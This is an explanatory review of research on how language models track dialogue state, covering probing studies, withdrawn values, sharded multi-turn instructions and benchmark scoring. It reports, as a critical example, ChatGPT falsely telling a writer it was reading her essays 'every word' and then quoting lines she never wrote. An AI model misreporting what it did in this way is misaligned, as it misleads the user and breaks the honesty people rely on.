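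Without examples in its prompt, ChatGPT got the whole state right on 13% of MultiWOZ turns. With two examples, this rose to 27%, compared with 60% for the best system trained for the task. Working from its own record of the state, ChatGPT brought the user to their goal in 31% of conversations without examples and 44% with them. When the researchers supplied the correct state, these rates rose to 47% and 68%. Because ChatGPT did much better with the correct state, the study is weaker support than it may seem for the idea that a model can steer a conversation it isn't tracking.

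People who chatted with ChatGPT were more successful than the automatic scores suggested. They reached their whole goal in 76% of 25 conversations, with about one clarification or correction per conversation. In a fixed test conversation, the user can't notice and correct errors.

Heck, Lubis and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking*, got a joint goal accuracy of 31.5% from ChatGPT without giving it any examples, more than twice the 13%. They used a different prompt, a different version of MultiWOZ and different scoring rules, so a low score partly reflects how researchers ask for the state and compare it with the labels. One listed error was "high-end" where the label was "expensive", which hardly shows that the model had misunderstood.

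Other errors show more about whether a model has followed the conversation, because avoiding them requires using earlier turns, not just copying a value from the latest message. ChatGPT did better than a strong specialised tracker on values that the user had stated outright, but worse on values that came from elsewhere in the conversation. It missed about 28% of the values that the system had proposed and the user had accepted. In the invented booking, this would mean leaving the hotel's name blank after the user said yes to the Garden House. When a user asked for a taxi to "the restaurant", ChatGPT recognised that a place was needed but entered "restaurant" instead of the restaurant's name.

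General models were still behind in more recent tests. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, report 38.4% joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ 2.2 for the best language model working alone, and 65.2% for their own combined system. In that system, small networks trained on MultiWOZ decide which slots the user has mentioned, and a language model (Llama 3.1 8B or Claude 3.7 Sonnet) fills in the values. Some of the 27-point gap may arise because the small networks learned the labellers' habits. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that tracking got worse when a second user joined the conversation. The strongest models of late 2026 are several generations newer than these and could do considerably better.

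### Does a model have to write the state down?

A poor score on explicit tracking might understate how well a language model follows a conversation. The model doesn't need to write out a belief state before it acts. Listing 30 slots in a set format is a separate task, and a model could fail at it while still sending the correct query.

Dokme and Heck (2026) test this directly in *Lost with a Map*. They had five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each converse with a simulated user on 1,000 MultiWOZ goals. In one condition, the model wrote its database query straight from the conversation. In others, the same model or a small separate tracker first wrote out the dialogue state, and ordinary software turned that into a query.

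| How the query came about | Query exactly right | Task success | Correct direct queries still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes it directly | 31.8% | 27.2% | – |
| Model writes the state first, no examples | 35.3% | 32.8% | 50.3% |
| Model writes the state first, ten examples | 39.3% | 36.3% | 52.3% |
| Separately trained tracker writes the state | 54.9% | 37.2% | 65.4% |
| Researchers supply the current state | 98.3% | 42.3% | – |

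The last column supports the objection. When a model's direct query was correct, writing out the state first spoiled it about half the time, so a wrong written state is poor evidence that the model would have acted wrongly. But the models did not track well when they acted directly either. They got fewer than a third of their queries exactly right, and writing the state down helped slightly more often than it hurt. The small tracker, with about 60 million parameters, did much better from the same kind of conversation, so the text usually contained what the models needed. (Whether that information was also present inside the models is a separate question.)

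These models are fairly small, and a stronger one might show a larger gap between what it can write down and what it can act on. A practical way to measure tracking is to compare the query with what the user currently wants. This requires no written belief state, and it separates tracking from the rest of the task better than the success rate does, since the models completed only 42.3% of the tasks even when almost every query was right.

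However, a query exists only when the model acts. If an agent thanks the user for the change to Tuesday but sends no query, a tester has nothing to compare until the agent books the room.

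## When a model loses track, is the information missing or unused?

Suppose an agent searches for a room from Monday after the user has changed the date to Tuesday. The model may have no trace of Tuesday left, or it may have Tuesday stored and search for Monday anyway. The query is the same in both cases, but if the developer has published the model's weights, researchers can look for a trace of Tuesday in its internal computation. Dokme and Heck did this kind of analysis on eight open models from 2024 and early 2025, which came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. None was a frontier model, so the findings may not carry over to the systems most people use now.

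### What a probe can show

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. When the model processes a later token, it can use the activations of earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, but it never changes them. If a user says "Monday" and later says "Tuesday", the activations for "Monday" stay the same.

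A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact about the conversation from these activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at one position, a linear probe gives each possible value $v$ the probability

$$P(v \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_v \cdot h + b_v}}{\sum_u e^{\,w_u \cdot h + b_u}},$$

where the researchers fit the weights $w$ and $b$ on labelled conversations. They then try the probe on new conversations. If it names the right day far more often than chance, the activations at that position contain information about the day.

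The model may still not use that information. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models short texts about objects in numbered boxes. After a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe could detect the removal at the word "jar" and, more accurately, at the box number. Erasing the signal at the box number did not change the model's answer, but erasing it at "jar" often made the model list the jar again, so the model had been relying on the signal that the probe read less accurately.

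A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf in which an internal signal steered a model's output in five cases where three decoding methods had all failed to find the answer. To establish that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to block, erase or replace it and see whether the output changes.

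### What is readable when the model acts

Dokme and Heck probed the activations at the last position before the model writes its database query. Across the eight models, the probes identified the active domain, such as hotels, with F1 scores of .926 to .976. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The probes scored lower on which slots the user had filled (.752 to .808) and what information the user had asked for (.662 to .802). The activations therefore contained a fairly good outline of the task just before the models acted.

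The outline mostly lacked the values. In 3,255 test cases, the user had stated a value three turns before the query. A probe applied to the user's own words identified the value with an accuracy of .961 to .993, but a probe applied at the point of action had an accuracy of only .182 to .313. The high accuracy is unsurprising, since a probe placed on the word "centre" has to do little more than recognise that word. The low accuracy could mean that the model had lost the value or that it had not yet retrieved it.

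To find out which, the researchers supplied the name of the slot, so that the text ended with something like "domain: hotel; area:". Accuracy at that position rose to between .618 and .942. The models evidently retrieve many values only once they have begun to write the slot. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the probe did well on slots with a short list of options (.82 to .98) but badly on names, times and booking numbers (.03 to .36). The model may copy a long name piece by piece from the user's message, in which case the whole name would never be present at one position.

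### Replaced values keep some influence

When a user changes a value, probes can still recover both the old and the new one. For 304 changes in the Schema-Guided Dialogue data, probes at the original mentions identified the old value with an accuracy of .868 to .898 and the new one with .885 to .941, where chance is .5. But a probe at the point of action was near chance (.477 to .576) at identifying which of the two was now in effect.

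The behaviour of at least the larger models shows that they had some ability to identify the current value, which the probe missed. In pairs of conversations that contained the same two values and differed only in the user's final instruction, the 70-billion-parameter Llama chose the correct value in both conversations in 72% of pairs. The small Qwen model did so in 3%. Random guessing would succeed in 25% of pairs, and always choosing the same value would never succeed, so the small Qwen model apparently made little use of the instruction.

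Dokme and Heck then stopped all later positions from attending to the words in which the user had stated a value. The models' accuracy in selecting the correct value fell from 47%–61% to 20%–24%. Blocking equally long stretches of text elsewhere changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models therefore depended on the user's original words, either directly or through later positions that had drawn on them.

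A second experiment tested whether those words lose their influence once the user takes them back. The researchers wrote 214 pairs of conversations in which the user states a value $v_1$, such as a price range, and later asks for $v_2$ instead. In one member of each pair the user finally confirms the change, and in the other the user cancels it and keeps $v_1$. The measure was the model's preference for the first value,

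$$z = \log P(v_1) - \log P(v_2).$$

Hiding the first value from the model lowered $z$ by 14.66 on average when that value was still in effect, and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. A drop of 6.31 means the odds of the first value fell by a factor of about 550. Some drop is expected in both cases because the researchers hid the only mention of the value, so the difference between the two drops is better evidence. It shows that a withdrawn value loses more than half of its influence on this scale and keeps the rest.

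Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found the same effect with bare corrections, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Compared with a control version in which Thursday was the day of a dinner, the retracted statement multiplied the odds of "Thursday" coming next by roughly 2 to 10 in eight of nine open models. "Thursday" was therefore likelier than it should have been, though this doesn't mean that the models answered "Thursday". In six of the models, the old day influenced the answer through later text, including the correction itself. In the other three, the answer also drew directly on the original statement. Ding concludes that adding a correction to a model's text is less effective than removing the error.

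This influence seldom decides the outcome. Over 6,000 simulated goals, the small Qwen model searched with an old value in 29 of the 753 cases where the user had changed one (4%), and the 8-billion-parameter Llama in 121 of 884 (14%). When Dokme and Heck hid the old value and let the model write the query again, this corrected 17 of 28 usable Qwen cases and 47 of the 121 Llama cases. Hiding unrelated text corrected 7% to 11%. Old values therefore cause some of these errors, but most of Llama's errors remained, either because they had another cause or because hiding the old value did not undo its effect. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026), which examined only behaviour, reports that earlier values interfered with recall of the latest one in all 39 models tested.

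### Append, select and deploy

When a user changes the day from Monday to Tuesday, a classical dialogue tracker overwrites the old value. Dokme and Heck describe language models as working in three steps instead. First, the conversation accumulates, with old and new values side by side (append). When the model acts, it has to determine which value currently applies (select) and then use that value in the query (deploy).

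Research on simpler tracking puzzles supports this picture. Tang and colleagues trained probes to read every object's location at the end of a text about boxes. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama 13B. Probes that only had to identify the contents of the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time. The model had gathered the relevant facts when the question arrived, rather than tracking every object throughout the text.

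Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion from texts in which two boxes swap contents. The four Gemma and Llama models they studied left the original pairings of box and object in place and applied the swap only when answering. In one of the Gemma models, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

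A model that works out the state on demand can still answer correctly every time a tester asks what is in the box, so working this way is not a failure of tracking. But the model has to find the answer again whenever it acts, and its method can be crude. In the models that Tang and colleagues studied, an instruction to remove an object marked the object as gone, regardless of which box the instruction named. They therefore predicted that the models would fail on instructions that should change nothing. For example, if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama 13B omitted the hat from the contents of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. Existing tests had missed the fault because each object appeared in only one box, so removing it everywhere always gave the right answer.

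### Which step fails?

Dokme and Heck used two measurements to sort each slot that a model left out of its queries during simulated conversations. A probe estimated whether the model represented the slot as active. They also gave the model the slot's name and checked whether it preferred the correct value to the alternatives. Then they tried to repair the model's query by adding only the missing slot name and letting the model fill in the value.

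| Type of omission | What the measurements showed | Qwen 7B: cases | Repaired | Llama 8B: cases | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Slot seems inactive | 230 | 47.8% | 152 | 12.5% |
| Binding | Slot active, but a wrong value preferred | 38 | 13.2% | 28 | 3.6% |
| Deployment | Slot active, and no wrong value clearly preferred | 197 | 93.4% | 72 | 48.6% |
| Ambiguous | Measurements undecided | 222 | 55.4% | 113 | 13.3% |

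The gap between 93% and 13% for Qwen partly reflects the method, because the sorting and the repair both give the model the slot name. A binding case is defined as one where the model ranks a wrong value above the right one even when given that name, so supplying it again should rarely help. The structure cases are more surprising, because Qwen gave the right value in almost half of them once it had the name, even though the probe had classified those slots as inactive.

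Across all four types, giving the model only the slot name repaired about 61% of Qwen's 687 omissions and 19% of Llama's 365. Some of these repairs may be lucky guesses, since a slot such as parking has few possible values. Even so, Qwen could supply most of the information it had left out when given the slot name, but Llama's results don't support the same conclusion. The mix of types also varied between models, with deployment cases making up 55% of omissions in the small OLMo model and 11% in the small Mistral.

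### Correcting queries from the model's own activations

If a model's activations show which slots are active, software can use them to correct its queries. Dokme and Heck built such a program, the State–Action Controller. It adds a slot to the model's query if the probe gives that slot a probability above .70, and proposes deleting a slot if its probability is below .50. Simple rules find the added slot's value in the user's messages and block a deletion if the user's latest statement still supports the slot. The language model stays unchanged and generates no extra text.

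Across 1,000 simulated goals for each of five models, the controller raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8% to 62.1%, and task success from 27.2% to 37.1%. It left 96.5% of already correct queries intact. When the researchers replayed it on the sorted omissions, it restored 83% of deployment cases and 13% of binding cases. This gap is expected, since the controller can identify which slots matter but has to look up their values in the text.

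Part of the improvement had little to do with following the conversation. Just deleting entries that the database doesn't accept, such as "area: Cambridge" where the area should be a part of the city, raised the share of exact queries to 44.5%, which accounts for about two-fifths of the controller's gain. A model that makes this mistake has filled in the form badly but may still have followed the user.

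The controller also did less well on conversations written by people, where exact queries rose from 16.8% to 32.6%. Because it reads only the user's messages, it often finds no value when the user accepts a suggestion by saying something like "book it".

With the controller, the models averaged 37.1%, not far below the 42.3% they reached with near-perfect queries. Dokme and Heck treat the higher figure as a reference point rather than a strict ceiling, but it suggests that much of the failure has causes other than tracking. Results varied widely between models. Near-perfect queries raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo from 57.7% to 69.0%, but the small Llama only from 15.1% to 22.3%. Each model still wrote its own replies to the user in this condition, so Llama's remaining failures must come largely from how it used the search results, or from how the simulated user and the scoring program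 responded.

### Unused, or outweighed?

Several studies have found correct answers inside models that gave wrong ones. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value with .739 accuracy on trials the model had answered wrongly, which the paper takes as support for the idea that information can be "present but not used". *Claim Laundering* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that judge whether an agent's action on a phone has succeeded. Probes of their activations separated successes from failures with an AUROC of .77 to .80. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so .5 is guessing.) The models' own output scores reached only .51 to .61 on the phone cases where a record claimed success. The probe results cover a broader set of cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

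Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why such results don't prove that a model discarded the answer. Their counterexample, adapted to the hotel booking, is a model that gives each day a score and answers with the higher-scoring one. Monday always scores 0. Tuesday scores −2 if the user wants Monday and −1 if the user wants Tuesday. The model therefore always answers "Monday", even when the user wants Tuesday and a probe can read "Tuesday" in its activations. But the user's choice can also be read from Tuesday's score, so it did reach the output, though it didn't raise that score enough to change the answer.

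In information theory, the quantity that would show a real loss is

$$I(Z; R \mid S) = H(Z \mid S) - H(Z \mid R),$$

where $Z$ is the correct answer, $R$ the model's final internal state, $S$ its scores for the candidate answers, and $H$ the remaining uncertainty. In the example this is zero, although the probe is right on every error. Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for such a loss in Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, and detected none in its 193 errors late in training. They had few training examples for each answer, so a modest loss could have escaped them.

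Their other experiment shows that decodable information can be made to affect a model's answers. When they pushed the same model's activations towards the answer the probe had decoded, they corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random push of equal strength.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) compared a probe, which is a classifier trained by the researchers, with the model's output layer on a grammar task. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 1.000, while the output layer and the model's answers both scored .792. The probe could extract the extra information, but there is no sign that the output layer could use it.

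When Dokme and Heck's models give a wrong value, what the user said often seems to have been outweighed, since hiding or replacing it changed the output so much. But when the models omit a slot, its value doesn't compete with others until something supplies the slot name.

### Is comprehension absent or partial?

Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, and can be true or false, even if the chatbot has no mind, intentions or understanding. In their view, meaning comes from the social conventions of the language. They stress that calling a sentence meaningful does not mean endorsing it, and that a false sentence is misleading because it has its ordinary meaning.

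Their main example is a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg had with ChatGPT in 2025. She sent links to her essays and asked which to show a literary agent. ChatGPT called one of them stunning, and when she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." It had not retrieved the essays, and it went on to quote lines that she had never written. The information was missing from the model, so even a perfect probe would not have found it, but the replies were still fluent. "Absent comprehension" fairly describes this failure.

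"Without comprehension" is a poor description of an omission that the model can fill correctly as soon as it sees the slot's name. Filling it may only require copying a word from the user's message, which ELIZA could also do. The paired conversations are stronger evidence because the same word in the same position had less influence on all eight models after the user had withdrawn it, a distinction ELIZA could not make. The effect on the models' actual choices ranged from very large in the small Qwen model to slight in the small OLMo, so the ability is real but varies between models.

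The working definition of comprehension is state tracking, which includes acting on the state. A model that omits the user's price range has therefore failed on that turn, even if a probe can find the price range inside it. The internal evidence changes the explanation for the failure, and therefore the remedy. Better retrieval would have helped with Guinzburg's essays, but it would not help when a value is already in the conversation and never reaches the query.

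Other failures fit neither description well. CodeLlama's rule for removed objects is a representation the model can use, but it represents the wrong thing. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes many failures to a mismatch between what users express and how models interpret it, rather than to a lack of capacity. A model that misreads a request may then keep accurate track of the wrong request.

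How much of this applies to frontier models is uncertain. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B carried readable information about the previous person in a list but did not use it to answer direct questions about that person. The paper also tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where one word has to be linked to two people at once. Most of the models tested, including GPT-4o and several large open models, struggled with these sentences, which the researchers think may be a result of the same limit. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded, but the researchers could observe only their behaviour, so nobody outside the companies can say whether they store such links differently. Better handling of single sentences has not removed the wider problem, since *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5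 still did worse as users changed their requests in more complicated ways.

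## What happens when a request arrives in pieces or is changed?

People usually start with a rough request, then add details over several messages and sometimes change their minds. To measure how much this hurts a model's performance, researchers give the model the same task twice, once in a single message as a single-turn control and once spread over a conversation.

### One instruction in several messages

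Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, built such a test from existing benchmarks. One of their arithmetic problems concerns Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting and needs 60. In what they call a sharded conversation, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. The answer is five hours in both versions.

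A language model cut each instruction into pieces, called shards, and reworded them as casual messages. The researchers joined the shards into one message, both in order and shuffled, and dropped any instruction on which models' average score fell below 80% of the original. They reviewed the rest by hand. This left 600 instructions across six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations.

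In most of these tasks, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It chose the next shard based on the tested model's last reply and revealed at most one per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. The tested model could therefore try again after each message and needed only one correct answer, an advantage it didn't have in the control.

The study covered 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Nearly every score fell when the instruction arrived in pieces, and on average models lost 39% of their single-turn score. Rewording explains little of the drop, since models kept 95.1% of their single-turn score when they received all the pieces in one message. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made the results much less reliable.

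Translation was an exception. GPT-4o scored 40.9 when it received a document two sentences at a time and 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation valid, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer to Jay's problem. Models seem to struggle when a new message requires them to revise what they have worked out.

### Less able or less reliable?

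Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each format and used the spread of the scores to separate two kinds of loss. If $S$ is the set of scores for one instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100, then

$$\text{aptitude} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Laban and colleagues concluded that models become much less reliable in conversation but only slightly less able. They measured aptitude, which is roughly how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability, which is the gap between its best and worst runs. In sharded conversations, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical instruction, the best and worst runs were 50 points apart.

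That conclusion depends partly on the definitions. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so each run on them scores 0 or 100. A model that solves an instruction in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it then solves the instruction in only three of ten runs, its aptitude is still 100, and the whole loss counts as unreliability. The results do show that models could often still solve the task in some runs, but that helps little if a user has only one conversation.

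Reducing the randomness in the model's word choice barely helped. At the lowest setting for both the tested model and the simulated user, unreliability remained around 30 in sharded conversations, compared with 2.8 for GPT-4o and 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini when they received the original instruction in one message. Even at that setting, models occasionally produce a different word, which can change the rest of the conversation if it occurs in an early reply.

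### Answering too early

Shaikh and colleagues found that models seldom ask for missing details, and models often guess instead. In the code and arithmetic tasks, models averaged a score of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. All 15 models did better when they waited. This is only an association, since some instructions may both invite early answers and be harder to solve. Still, models that started early had more attempts at a correct answer, which should have raised their scores.

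A model's early guess can persist as a conversation continues. In one case, a user asked for the total calories in some pastries before giving the details. Llama 3.1 8B made up descriptions of four pastries, kept revising them as the user supplied the real facts, and finally reported the calories for only the mini blueberry muffins.

Answers also tended to get longer as models added to earlier attempts instead of starting again. By the end of a sharded conversation, they were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same request in one message. Even the correct programs were 27% longer. In the summarising task, where the user supplied new documents at each turn, models neglected documents from the middle of the conversation. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to the newest documents and 8% were to those from the second or third turn.

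### Changes that the user accepts or rejects

The user in these conversations adds information but never takes anything back. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Intent-Eval, a benchmark that adds proposed changes to 414 of the same tasks, covering code, databases, tools and arithmetic.

One task asks what a chef spent on four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. The answer is 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300. After mentioning the four bags, the user may suggest two instead, which would make the answer $150. The user then accepts or rejects the suggestion before giving the weight and the price. The table shows what happens in each condition of the onion task and the average accuracy of eight models over all 414 tasks.

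| Condition | What the user adds after "4 bags" | Correct answer for the onions | Mean accuracy, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | – | $300 | 91.7% |
| In pieces | Nothing | $300 | 55.4% |
| In pieces, neutral clarification | Two questions about why the number of bags matters | $300 | 51.0% |
| In pieces, change accepted | Suggests 2 bags, then agrees to the change | $150 | 49.9% |
| In pieces, change rejected | Suggests 2 bags, then says to ignore it | $300 | 47.4% |

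The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Stronger models exist, but these results show that the problem persisted in models newer than the 2025 generation.

The rejected change is the most revealing condition, because a model that ignored both extra messages would get the right answer. GPT-5.6 Luna still got a problem about two people's pay wrong. The user suggested raising one person's rate from $0.80 to $0.90 a task and then said, "That revision does not work for me." The model used $0.90 and answered $8 instead of $6. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake when the user agreed to raise a car payment from 20% to 21% of a paycheck. It calculated with 20%, and its answer was off by $24.

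Across ten models, when the user rejected a change, 59.6% of the answers that became wrong contained the rejected value. When the user accepted a change, 31.0% of the answers that became wrong contained the old value. These figures probably overstate how often those values caused the error, because the check searched the whole reply, including any explanation. It would have counted a reply that correctly described the change as rejected but contained some other mistake.

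Changes caused about as much trouble when everything was in one message. An accepted change lowered performance by 5.7 percentage points and a rejected one by 7.5, compared with 5.6 and 8.1 in the sharded conversations. A model's difficulty with changes therefore seems separate from its difficulty with scattered information. But the single-message wording is awkward. After stating that the chef bought four bags, the message adds "The chef bought 2 bags of onions. Okay, let's do that." A reader could reasonably take this to mean two more bags.

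Repeated changes lowered accuracy further. In four models, accuracy fell by 20.8 points after four rejected proposals, compared with 8.1 points after four neutral exchanges. This is consistent with the experiments of Dokme and Heck, which suggest that a withdrawn value keeps some of its influence inside the model.

### How much of the drop comes from the test?

The models' scores follow a strange pattern that the average of 55.4% doesn't show. The next table gives the scores of five of the eight models when the task arrived in pieces, with their scores for the original single message in brackets.

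| Model | Code | Database | Tool calls | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% (45.0%) | 22.4% (79.4%) | 55.8% (93.3%) | 34.0% (75.7%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.0% (92.0%) | 42.1% (93.5%) | 40.4% (98.1%) | 69.9% (97.1%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% (96.0%) | 43.0% (94.4%) | 41.3% (86.5%) | 76.7% (95.1%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.0% (99.0%) | 42.1% (99.1%) | 37.5% (98.1%) | 72.8% (97.1%) |
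| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% (97.0%) | 42.1% (94.4%) | 51.0% (95.2%) | 65.0% (95.1%) |

The four newest models kept nearly all of their single-turn performance on code. Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks, though they differ greatly in ability. The weakest model ranked first on tool calls. The scores probably reflect more than how well each model followed the conversation, since Gemini 3.7 Flash did so well on code but worse than Llama 3.1 8B on tool calls.

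Chen and colleagues suggest that progress in conversational coding explains the good results on code, but they don't explain the bunching on databases. The simulated user is an unlikely cause. Chen and colleagues inspected 2,345 of its messages and found that 98.6% of those meant to reveal a shard conveyed the necessary information. Laban and colleagues found no simulation errors that affected the outcome in the database conversations they inspected.

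Splitting the requests doesn't seem to have removed much information either. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o scored 91.7% on database tasks when it received all the shards in one message, and 42.3% when they arrived one at a time. Chen and colleagues also raised Gemma's database score from 42.1% to 64.5% by training it on similar conversations, so the conversations contain enough information to solve at least 64.5% of the tasks.

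Scoring is a more likely cause, particularly for tool calls. Intent-Eval scores only the final reply. One of its tasks asks for the areas of three triangular gardens, which requires three calls to a calculator. If the user describes one garden per message and the model makes each call as soon as it can, its last reply may contain only the third call. The scoring program would then mark that reply wrong because the other two calls are missing. In real use, though, repeating completed calls could be a mistake, since it might book the same room twice.

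Several results fit this explanation. The 2025 study also required all the calls in one answer, and there too Llama 3.1 8B (45.5%) beat Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.3%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (33.3%). Training raised Gemma's score on tool calls from 40.4% to 82.7%, and part of that gain could come from learning what a complete final reply should contain. Counting the failed replies that contain only the newest call would show whether the explanation is right.

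For databases, the scoring program runs the model's query and compares the result with the correct one. A model that guessed early that the user wanted extra columns and kept them would fail even if it found the right rows. Laban and colleagues found that even correct queries were 14% longer in sharded conversations than in the control. A Python function with unnecessary code can still pass its tests, because the extra code need not change the output. This could explain the contrast between databases and code, but again nobody seems to have checked it against the failed answers.

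The drop in accuracy from neutral clarification is also less general than it looks. Across all eight models and four tasks, neutral clarification produced a net loss of 147 correct answers. Three models' losses on code account for 83 of these. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99% to 68%, Claude Sonnet 5 from 88% to 58%, and Gemma from 76% to 54%. There was no net loss on databases. The extra questions in the code tasks concerned only the function's name. When the user proposed a new name and then rejected it, which should be more confusing, Gemini still scored 94% and Claude 81%.

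Arithmetic probably gives the cleanest estimate, since the answer is a single number. However, the scoring program takes the last number in the reply, so it could score the wrong one if the model adds a chatty closing sentence. The eight models averaged 93.6% when the request came in one message, 64.1% when it came in pieces, 62.0% after neutral clarification, 57.3% after an accepted change and 53.0% after a rejected one. Scores therefore fall substantially even in the task where the scoring method should matter least, but the overall drop of 36 points probably exaggerates how much models lose track.

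A large study of question answering found a smaller effect. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions into clues and gave them to ten models that could retrieve documents before answering. Over 1.5 million conversations, the systems lost 11.7% of their single-turn score when the search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% when it used only the latest one. For some systems, much of the loss appeared even when the question was reworded as a list of clues in a single message, because the search was sensitive to wording.

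### Missing intent or the model's own words?

Calling models unreliable describes how their scores vary, but it doesn't explain why a model that can solve the task in one message fails in conversation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* places the fault in how the model interprets the user. It divides the probability of a reply $R$, given a conversation $C$, into two parts:

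$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C).$$

Here $I$ is a possible intention of the user. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known intention, which single-turn scores show to be high. The second is its ability to infer the intention from the conversation, so the failure must lie there. According to this account, a model that receives an incomplete request assumes what an average user would want, and a larger model only gets better at guessing this.

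This is a good description of the early turns, when the user has left things out. It explains wrong final answers less well, because a sharded conversation contains the whole instruction by the end. The same paper proposes having a second model, called a mediator, rewrite the conversation as one complete request for the first model to answer. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with about 91% in the single-turn control. The mediator had some general rules drawn from a few examples of each task, but its facts about the particular request came from the same conversation. The conversation must therefore have contained the necessary information in many of the cases where GPT-5.2 had failed.

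The mediator's success doesn't prove that misread intentions were the cause, either. The published example of its rules includes an instruction to ignore the assistant's earlier replies. Its rewritten request therefore leaves out the model's own guesses and premature answers, which may have misled the model.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of those replies directly in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. In 2,973 finished sharded conversations, they kept the user's messages but replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". They then had the same model write a new final answer. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from .550 to .577. On average, an empty acknowledgement was slightly more useful as context than the model's own replies.

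The effect of replacing the replies varied widely across tasks and models. Scores on tool calls rose by .223, as one would expect if models had been leaving out calls they had already made. Scores on code fell by .133, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. Scores rose for GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, but fell by .149 for DeepSeek V3.2.

The same five models differed less in how much their scores fell when the instruction arrived in pieces. The drop was .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest single-turn score but the second-smallest drop.

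A shorter context can't explain the benefit of replacing replies. In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of each original reply. The gain was .068, practically the same as the .069 from using the word once per reply.

They then selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than in the single-turn control, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements may be luck, because models often give different results when the same conversation is run again. Each conversation had about six replies to replace. If a re-run with no edits had a one-in-six chance of doing better, six attempts would produce at least one improvement in about two-thirds of conversations. Luck probably doesn't explain all the improvements, since 43 of 60 selected replacements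 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. But the share of failures that depended on a single harmful reply is probably below 63.7%.

An experiment by Laban and colleagues helps to weigh these explanations. At the end of a sharded conversation, the simulated user repeated everything it had said in one message. GPT-4o's average over four tasks could then be compared across four formats:

| What GPT-4o received | Score | Change from the row above |
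|---|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 93.0% | – |
| All the shards in one message | 90.9% | −2.1 |
| A sharded conversation, then everything repeated at the end | 76.6% | −14.3 |
| A sharded conversation | 59.1% | −17.5 |

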